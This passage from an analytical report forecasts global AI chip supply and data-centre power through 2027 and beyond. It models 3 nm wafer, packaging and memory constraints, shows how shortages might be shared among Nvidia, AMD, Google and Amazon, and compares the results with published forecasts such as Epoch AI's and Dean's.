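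The central estimate is about 25% higher than the recent trend suggests, mainly because it counts each Rubin as 3.5 Blackwells. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's stock of accelerators has grown 3.3 times a year. That stock passed 15 million H100e in 2025. Together these figures imply sales of about 10.5 million H100e in 2025 and 66 million in 2027.

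CoWoS looks less restrictive in this projection than in most reports. 华尔街见闻 cites an estimate that packaging will be about 700,000 wafers short in 2027, which is roughly how far all customers' bookings exceed TSMC's capacity. But many of those bookings are for processors and switches that other companies can package. Packaging companies outside TSMC should reach 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, up from 50,000 a year earlier. If they grow steadily, their capacity for the year will be about 780,000 wafers, more than the table's total of 580,000.

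The plans would use 88% of the projected HBM supply, but that supply figure is an upper limit, so the actual margin is smaller. The plans require memory makers to produce about 29% more HBM in 2027 than in 2026. If output grows by only 20%, HBM will run out before 3 nm wafers do.

The 3 nm result depends on an estimate of 6.4 Rubins per wafer, which nobody has measured directly and which probably allows for the other 3 nm chips in each system. If we counted only Rubin's computing dies and assumed Blackwell's die size and yield, the figure would be about 18 Rubins per wafer. Total demand would then be under one million wafers, and there would be no shortage.

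UBS's estimates, reported by 华尔街见闻, offer a partial check. The bank expects Broadcom to take 16% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027 and Nvidia 30%. Of 2.2 million wafers, Broadcom would get 352,000, almost exactly what its 4.9 million TPUs need. Nvidia would get 660,000, a quarter less than in the table. If so, either 8.6 Rubins fit on a wafer or Nvidia will make only 4.2 million of them. Fitting 8.6 on a wafer would save 231,000 wafers, but UBS also expects cloud AI products to make up only 72% of 3 nm demand, compared with Chiam and colleagues' 86%. That would leave AI with 308,000 fewer wafers, so the shortage would remain.

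This check omits some parts, including the glass cloth and base layers used in large packages. DIGITIMES expects shortages of both, which could limit the supply of the largest chips even if wafers and memory were plentiful.

### Three ways to share a shortage

At the low end of the supply range, only 1.36 million 3 nm wafers are left for the four vendors, 12% fewer than they need. The volumes then have to satisfy

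U_Rubin ÷ 6.4 + (U_AMD + U_Google + U_Amazon) ÷ 14 ≤ 1.36 million

where each U is a number of packages. Blackwell doesn't appear because it uses an older process. Many combinations satisfy this limit, so a forecaster has to assume a rule for who gets the wafers:

- **Proportional cuts:** Every chip that uses 3 nm wafers loses the same percentage.
- **Nvidia first:** Nvidia gets everything it planned, and the others share the rest in proportion to their plans.
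- **Most H100e per wafer:** TSMC cuts the chips that provide the least computing power per wafer first. Trainium3 provides 18 H100e per wafer, a TPU 35 and Rubin 57.

| | Plans | Proportional cuts | Nvidia first | Most H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia packages | 8.20 million | 7.53 million | 8.20 million | 8.20 million |
| AMD packages | 0.90 million | 0.79 million | 0.65 million | 0.90 million |
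| Google packages | 6.40 million | 5.65 million | 4.62 million | 5.47 million |
| Amazon packages | 1.80 million | 1.59 million | 1.30 million | 0.20 million |
| Total packages | 17.30 million | 15.56 million | 14.77 million | 14.77 million |
| Total H100e | 83 million | 74 million | 76 million | 79 million |
| Nvidia's share of H100e | 68% | 68% | 75% | 72% |
| AMD's share | 9% | 9% | 7% | 10% |
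| Google's share | 19% | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| Amazon's share | 4% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The choice of rule changes total computing power by only 6%, but it changes Google's output by a million chips and Amazon's by a much larger percentage. A forecast of world supply can therefore be fairly reliable even if nobody knows how wafers will be divided among the companies, but a forecast of one company's fleet can't.

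Counting packages would also be misleading, because proportional cuts leave the most packages but the least computing power. These cuts shift wafers from Rubin to much slower chips.

None of the rules matches TSMC's behavior exactly. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominate its advanced capacity, which supports giving Nvidia some priority. But Amazon has recently gained 3 nm wafers, the opposite of what the third rule predicts. Nvidia's share of CoWoS bookings also falls from 56% in 2026 to 45% in 2027, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by 华尔街见闻. Proportional cuts are the best default, and supplying Nvidia first is the alternative to test.

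Customers also reallocate wafers among their own products. Google's shift from the 8i to the 8t, which Jiemian News reported, would barely change this calculation if the two chips use similar amounts of silicon. Nvidia could replace some missing Rubins with Blackwells, but each Blackwell would provide less than 30% of the computing power of the Rubin it replaced.

### Why the vendors' errors move together

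Adding the four vendors' high cases gives 22.5 million packages and 105 million H100e. Those chips would need 1.93 million 3 nm wafers, 17% more than the 1.65 million left for the four vendors at the top of the supply range. The four high cases therefore cannot all happen together, although each might be reasonable on its own. Cutting them proportionally to fit the wafer supply lowers the total to 91 million H100e.

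Suppose Google gets wafers for an extra million TPUs while the total wafer supply stays the same. The TPUs need 71,000 wafers, which could have made 457,000 Rubins. Google gains 2.5 million H100e and Nvidia loses 4 million, so the world total falls by 1.5 million. A forecaster who raised the Google estimate without lowering another vendor's would have forecast an increase.

The largest TPU forecasts have the same problem. Mizuho's survey of suppliers, reported by 华尔街见闻, implies 10.7 million TPUs in 2027. At 14 TPUs per wafer, these would take half of the 3 nm wafers available to the four vendors in the middle case.

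A shortage that affects everyone has the opposite effect on the errors. If HBM supply falls 10% below what the plans require and memory makers spread the shortage evenly, each vendor loses 10% and the total falls by 8.3 million H100e. If each vendor's estimate instead had an independent error of 10%, some errors would cancel out. The typical error in the total is the square root of the sum of the squares:

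√(5.7² + 0.8² + 1.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 6.0 million H100e

Independence reduces the error by less than 30%, because Nvidia's estimate dominates the sum. With four equal vendors it would halve the error.

A simulation should therefore start by drawing the shared inputs (wafer supply, memory supply and the amount of each used per chip), then divide the result among the vendors. Drawing the four vendors' volumes separately and adding them would make the high end too high and understate the risk of a shortage that hits all four. The low cases add up to 65 million H100e, which is a reasonable low estimate only because one cause, such as a memory shortage or late 3 nm lines, could reduce all four volumes at once. The projected range for 2027 is about 65–91 million H100e.

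### From yearly sales to running chips

The central estimate of 82 million H100e counts chips delivered during 2027. The installed base at time T is

B(T) = S(T − L) − S(T − R)

where S is everything sold up to a given date, L is the time from sale to operation and R is how long a chip stays in service. The table uses a quarter of a year for L and three years for R. The first is an assumption, and the second is the short end of Epoch AI's range.

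| | H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold through 2025 | 15 million |
| Sold in 2026 (est.) | 30 million |
| Sold in 2027 | 82 million |
| Sold in the last quarter of 2027 and not yet running | −29 million |
| Sold through 2024 and since retired | −4.5 million |
| Running at the end of 2027 | About 94 million |

The 2026 estimate includes about 21 million H100e from Nvidia, 6.5 million from TPUs and small amounts from Amazon and AMD. The installation lag matters far more than chip retirement, because sales are growing so fast that the final quarter provides about 35% of the year's computing power.

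The chips sold through 2025 and the rest of their data centers draw about 20 gigawatts, and those sold in 2026 add roughly 21. For 2027, the calculation uses 2.8 kilowatts per Rubin or MI400 chip, 2.2 per Blackwell, 1.7 per TPU and 1.2 per Trainium3, based on the vendors' contracts and site plans. Chips sold in 2027 add about 37 gigawatts, of which 24 would be running by December. After retirements, the total running then is about 58 gigawatts, 25 more than at the end of 2026. It could be several gigawatts higher, because some of the per-chip figures may leave out cooling.

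The total is close to the 62 gigawatts that Dean projected in April 2025 for AI data centers in 2027, but that was also a forecast of demand. Recent reports suggest that operators are already short of power. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台* (2026) describes a huge stock of unfinished systems at North American data centers that lack electricity. Broadcom's cautious outlook for 2027 reflects the same concern.

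Money appears to be a looser limit. The middle-case volumes imply a little over $800 billion of sales, and JPMorgan expects cloud companies alone to invest $1.41 trillion of capital in 2027.

Each gigawatt of power that operators failed to connect would idle about 2.2 million H100e of 2027 chips. If they connected only 15 gigawatts instead of 25, the installed base would be about 72 million H100e, even if vendors sold every chip in the projection. Operators might then retire old chips sooner, because the chips sold through 2024 use about 7 gigawatts, enough to run 2027 chips with more than three times as much computing power.

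### The inputs that matter most

The number of Rubins has the largest effect on 2027 sales. Uncertainty in revenue per Rubin package alone accounts for a range of nearly 15 million H100e before any supply limit. The difference between Amazon's low and high cases is less than 3 million H100e.

The next input is the supply of 3 nm wafers, together with the number each Rubin system uses. At the low end of the supply range, cutting the vendors' plans proportionally gives a total of 74 million H100e. At the high end, the vendors can meet their plans in full, for a total of 83 million. The installed base depends mainly on how many gigawatts of new data center power operators can connect before the end of 2027.

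## Published projections and how they have fared

Nobody can check the central estimate of 82 million H100e until early 2028. Forecasters have published world totals since early 2025, and the first year covered by some of those totals is now over. The main totals start from different evidence. Epoch AI adds up vendors' sales after the fact, while Dean multiplied factory output by chip efficiency. *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in the energy journal *Joule*, estimates power demand starting from TSMC's packaging capacity. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published Dean's forecast as part of its AI 2027 scenario and has also made longer projections. *Compute Forecast — Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026) extends one of those longer projections.

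| Published by | Date | Starts from | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Vendor sales | Chips sold since 2022 | Over 15 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Vendor sales | Chips sold through 2025 | About 20 million H100e |
| Dean | April 2025 | Chip area and efficiency | World stock | 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 100 million at the end of 2027 |
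| de Vries-Gao | June 2025 | CoWoS wafers | Average power use of systems made in 2023–2025 | 23 GW by the end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Dean's forecast | AI data center power | 435 GW by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | – | AI data center power | 300 GW by 2030 |
| Juijn and colleagues | June 2026 | The 300 GW estimate | AI data center power | About 370 GW by 2031 |

### Epoch AI's running total

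The 20 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of the increase from 15 million reflects gaps in the earlier data and a cautious summary of it, rather than a correction. Epoch AI's January data for Nvidia stopped on October 26, 2025, its TPU data stopped on November 2, and it had no data for AMD's last quarter. Even with these gaps, the quarterly estimates posted by late January add up to about 18 million, well above the summary's "more than 15 million". The Trainium2 overestimate had inflated that total by only about 0.7 million H100e, or 4%.

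The worked projection started from 15 million, and using the newer total changes two of its results. The number of H100e running at the end of 2027 rises slightly, from about 94 million to 96 million, while the trend changes more. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put sales through 2024 at just under 7 million H100e, which leaves about 13 million for 2025 instead of the 10.5 million used earlier. If sales then grow 2.5-fold each year, they reach 33 million in 2026 and 81 million in 2027, almost the same as the central estimate, so the earlier 25% gap between the projection and the trend came from the old starting point.

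Epoch AI has published two growth rates. In January 2026 it reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. To get this, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales:

log(H100e sold in quarter t) = a + b × t

With natural logarithms, annual growth is e^(4b), because a year has four quarters. The interval allows for quarters that fall above or below the line, but it assumes that one line fits the whole period. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, after Nvidia launched the H100, and 2.5 times a year since 2024. The newer rate is below the bottom of the old interval, although each reasonably describes the period it covers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, uses the 2.5 rate.

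Growth may have slowed further since then. Epoch AI says that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July.

A change in coverage also inflates the older growth rate. Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begins only in 2024, so their earlier sales are missing. Epoch AI expects this to matter little because it estimates that the three made up less than 10% of production in early 2024, but its own table shows them with about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024. Still, excluding them from the whole series lowers annual growth by less than a tenth.

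H100e also understates the growth in what the chips can do. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* on November 18 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean estimated how much chip area the factories would produce each year and how much computing power each unit of area would provide:

H100e produced = area in H100-sized chips × performance per unit of area (H100 = 1)

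For 2025, that was 9 million × 1.22, or 11 million H100e. For 2027, it was 25 million × 2.4, or 60 million. He expected performance per unit of area to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, as it had in the past, and chip area to grow by a factor of 1.65, so computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25.

The 1.65 figure came from packaging and memory, which Dean expected to be the bottlenecks. He thought both industries would double their raw capacity every year, then divided that factor of two by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

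| Year | Dean: produced | Epoch AI: sold | Dean: world stock | Epoch AI: total sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million | 18 million | About 20 million |

Dean wrote in early 2025, so only the last row tests his forecast. His total and Epoch AI's cover different chips, so they need adjusting before they can be compared. Dean excludes chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. These include the H20, the TPU v5e and Amazon's older chips, which make up about 0.9 million H100e of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI excludes chips from Meta, Microsoft and other small designers, which it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's stock, or at most about 2 million H100e. Subtracting the first group from Epoch AI's total and adding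 the second gives 19–21 million, so Dean's 18 million is about 5–15% too low.

The two also define an H100e differently, but this hardly matters for 2025. Dean used 16-bit speeds to project new chips. Most chips sold by then ran 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so comparing them with the H100 at either speed gives nearly the same ratio.

Whether the chips were running matters more. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, but some chips spend extra time with server makers first. Dean calls his total "available" compute. If he meant running chips, his total was too high, but he built it from shipments, so chips sold are the closer match.

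Dean's projection was close to the right level, but its growth rate was too low. He projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow by a factor of 2.1 in 2025, and Epoch AI found that it tripled. Dean's higher starting count offset the low growth rate. His count was higher partly because Epoch AI excludes chips sold before 2022.

The result for 2026 is still provisional. Dean projected production of 25 million H100e and a stock of 40 million. The vendor estimates in the worked projection give sales of about 30 million, and Epoch AI's 2.5-times trend gives 33 million. Either figure would bring cumulative sales to at least 50 million by the end of the year, so Dean's stock projection is probably at least a fifth too low.

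The choice of unit could determine whether Dean's projection for 2027 was too high or too low. Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 petaflops in 16-bit, about six times the H100. The finished chip is only about four times as fast in 16-bit, but 8.8 times as fast in 8-bit. Counting chips by 16-bit speed lowers the central estimate for 2027 from 82 million H100e to about 55 million, slightly below Dean's 60 million. Under Dean's written definition, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, Rubin would count as 8.8 H100s.

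Dean was right about raw packaging capacity, which roughly doubled in 2025 and has nearly doubled again in 2026, but wrong about logic wafers. He thought they were "very unlikely" to limit production before 2028, because AI would need at most about 40% of TSMC's combined 5 nm and 3 nm output by 2027. That percentage may be nearly right. On the supply estimates used earlier, AI would take about 45% of the combined output if 5 nm output stays at its 2025 level. But combining the two processes hid a shortage of 3 nm wafers, which most of the new accelerators need and of which AI's share is 86%.

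Spending has also run ahead of Dean's forecast. He expected $600 billion of AI data center spending in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI wrote in May that AI capital spending would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. Computing power is also ahead of his forecast, but by much less, so each H100e has cost more than he expected.

### From packaging wafers to power demand

De Vries-Gao wanted to know how much electricity AI uses, which the large cloud companies don't publish. He took analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity (126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024) and of the shares that went to Nvidia and AMD. He then multiplied each company's wafers by the number of packages per wafer. For example, the 115,059 wafers attributed to Nvidia's Hopper in 2024, at 29 packages per wafer, would make 3.34 million chips.

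Epoch AI's estimates for the same chips come from revenue, so they are a fairly independent check. The Nvidia rows include the versions for China.

| Chips | de Vries-Gao: produced | Epoch AI: sold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 774,000 | 286,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 802,000 | 1.01 million |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 3.34 million | 3.63 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 301,000 | 201,000 |
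| AMD MI300 series, 2024 | 393,000 | 435,000 |

De Vries-Gao's wafer-based estimates and Epoch AI's sales estimates agree within about 10% on the large 2024 volumes. The worst mismatch is for Ampere, the generation before Hopper. De Vries-Gao had no figures for Nvidia's 2023 product mix and split Nvidia's wafers equally between the two generations, but Nvidia had already moved mostly to Hopper. For Blackwell, Morgan Stanley had estimated 14 packages per wafer. De Vries-Gao cautiously used seven because of production problems. Using 14 would have given three times as many chips as Epoch AI's sales estimate.

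To get from chips to electricity, he multiplied their rated power by three factors:

average power = rated chip power × 1.79 × 0.65 × 1.2

The 1.79 covers the rest of the server, the 0.65 reflects how heavily operators use the hardware, and the 1.2 covers cooling and other site equipment. The result was up to 9.4 gigawatts for systems made in 2023 and 2024. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity in 2025, so de Vries-Gao assumed that the chips made that year would together need twice as much power as the 2024 chips. This brought the total to 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

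Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. This is more than de Vries-Gao's 23 gigawatts, but it implies less rated chip power. Epoch AI multiplies rated chip power by 2.5 and makes no reduction for hardware that isn't fully busy, so its estimate corresponds to 12 gigawatts of rated chip power. De Vries-Gao's corresponds to about 16.5, which would become 41 gigawatts under Epoch AI's method.

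This difference comes mainly from chips that Nvidia and AMD didn't make. The packaging method worked well for those two companies, whose chips from 2023 and 2024 have a rated power of 3.8 gigawatts in de Vries-Gao's estimate and about 3.7 in Epoch AI's. It worked poorly for the other 43% of the wafers. De Vries-Gao had no specifications for the chips on them and assumed that they would use as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's. That assumption added 2.9 gigawatts, but Google's and Amazon's chips from those two years add up to only about 1.2 in Epoch AI's table.

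Dean's figure of 15 gigawatts for the end of 2025 was half of Epoch AI's 30, although their chip totals were close. He assumed that each H100e added in 2025 would need 750 watts, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that even a GB200 needs about 830 watts of IT power per H100e before cooling, and that older chips need much more. The worked projection used 20 gigawatts for chips sold through 2025, so its 58 gigawatts for the end of 2027 could be up to 10 gigawatts too low if Epoch AI's figure is right.

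### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

The AI Futures Project's first forecast was 435 gigawatts by 2030. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast puts the group's newer estimate at 300 gigawatts. The group made that estimate for a scenario it was still writing in spring 2026.

The revision is larger than it appears from the two numbers alone. Dean's path began at 15 gigawatts, so power had to nearly double every year to reach 435 five years later. Reaching 300 gigawatts from the 30 that Epoch AI estimates requires growth of only about 1.6 times a year.

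Juijn and colleagues extended the 300 gigawatts to 2031 by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve whose growth slows as it nears a limit, and projected 373 gigawatts. They took their starting point from the AI Futures Project, so the agreement between the two forecasts is not independent support for either.

Juijn and colleagues also compared their forecast with a physical limit, the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced wafers. Manufacturers can add these machines only slowly. Building on an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, they assume that about 700 will exist by 2031. If all EUV capacity went to AI chips from 2026 on, it could produce enough for 780–870 gigawatts. If half did, the limit would be 390–430 gigawatts, a little above the forecast.

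That comparison sets the chips running at one time against everything the machines produce over six years, so it depends on how long chips last. If operators retired every chip after three years, all 373 gigawatts running at the end of 2031 would date from 2029 or later. The machines would also have had to make every chip running at the end of 2028, which should be well over 60 gigawatts. Total production would exceed 430 gigawatts, though it would probably stay below the full limit. If chips lasted longer, the machines would need to make fewer of them to meet the forecast.

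Each of these projections depends on a trend or ratio continuing to hold. Dean assumes that chip efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate and that wafer supply slows growth in chip production to 1.25 times a year after 2027. The logistic curve assumes that growth slows smoothly, with no sudden shortage or burst of new factories. The EUV limit assumes a fixed amount of lithography for each gigawatt of chips. A new design that needed more EUV steps would lower the limit, and chips that drew more power for the same silicon area would raise it.

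The timing of the slowdown matters most. Juijn and colleagues put current growth at about 2.2 times a year and expect that to fall to 1.25 by 2031. Five more years at 2.2 would bring the total to about 1,500 gigawatts, far more than EUV machines could support. Growth therefore has to slow at some point, but the EUV limit doesn't determine whether that happens in 2028 or 2030. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also describes bottlenecks that make the fastest near-term growth less likely. But it allows for a higher case after 2030, once investment has relieved those bottlenecks, which a smooth S-curve can't represent.

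Roadmaps contain too little after 2028 to settle the question. Nvidia has named Feynman for that year but hasn't given its speed, and Amazon's public plans stop at Trainium4. Most of the data centers for later years haven't been built either. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so operators don't yet have to start construction on a site for 2029. For the early 2030s, the number of lithography machines is a better guide to supply than any list of chips.

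### Trends compared with vendor sums

At the end of 2024, a forecaster could have assumed that the latest growth rate would continue. Nvidia's and Google's combined sales, measured in H100e, had grown 3.1 times that year. The table applies that rate to the world total for 2025 and Epoch AI's rate of 3.3 times to the total for 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest growth rate continues | 17 million H100e | 43 million H100e |
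| Dean's forecast | 11 million | 25 million |
| Sales | About 13 million | 30–33 million (est.) |

The trend was too high in 2025 and probably will be again in 2026, because both growth rates included part of the boom that followed ChatGPT. Dean's projections were too low both times, by a smaller margin. The comparison slightly favors the trend, because Epoch AI compiled the sales data later and nobody had such complete figures at the end of 2024.

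But Dean's method does not add up supply by vendor, and there is no published four-vendor sum for 2025 to test. Only some of the four vendors have forecasts with a track record. Morgan Stanley's Trainium2 forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, while UBS's TPU forecast for 2026 now looks more than a third too high. Nvidia's recent revenue guidance was slightly too low, but it covered only one quarter ahead.

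The record is too short to say which method is better. The 2026 column doesn't help either, because its lower figure is a sum across vendors and its upper figure is a trend, so using them to judge the two methods would be circular.

A cautious trend forecast has done reasonably well so far. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's computing capacity to grow two to three times this year, based on cloud companies' spending growth of about 70% and steady improvement in performance per dollar. The latest figure, 2.6 times over the past year, is in the middle of that range. Epoch AI has since estimated that improvement at 49% a year, which, combined with 70% spending growth, gives the 2.5-times growth it now observes (1.7 × 1.49).

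That improvement comes in jumps: performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell replaced Hopper. A vendor sum should handle such jumps better than a trend, because it places each one in the year the new chip ships instead of spreading it over several years. By the earlier price estimates, Rubin provides nearly twice as much 8-bit speed per dollar as Blackwell, and its first large year of sales falls mostly in 2027.

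The two methods now give almost the same total for that year, 81 and 82 million H100e, but only because both count 8-bit speed. If both counted 16-bit speed, the vendor sum would fall to 55 million, while the trend would still give about 81 million because chips sold through 2025 have nearly the same H100e by either measure.
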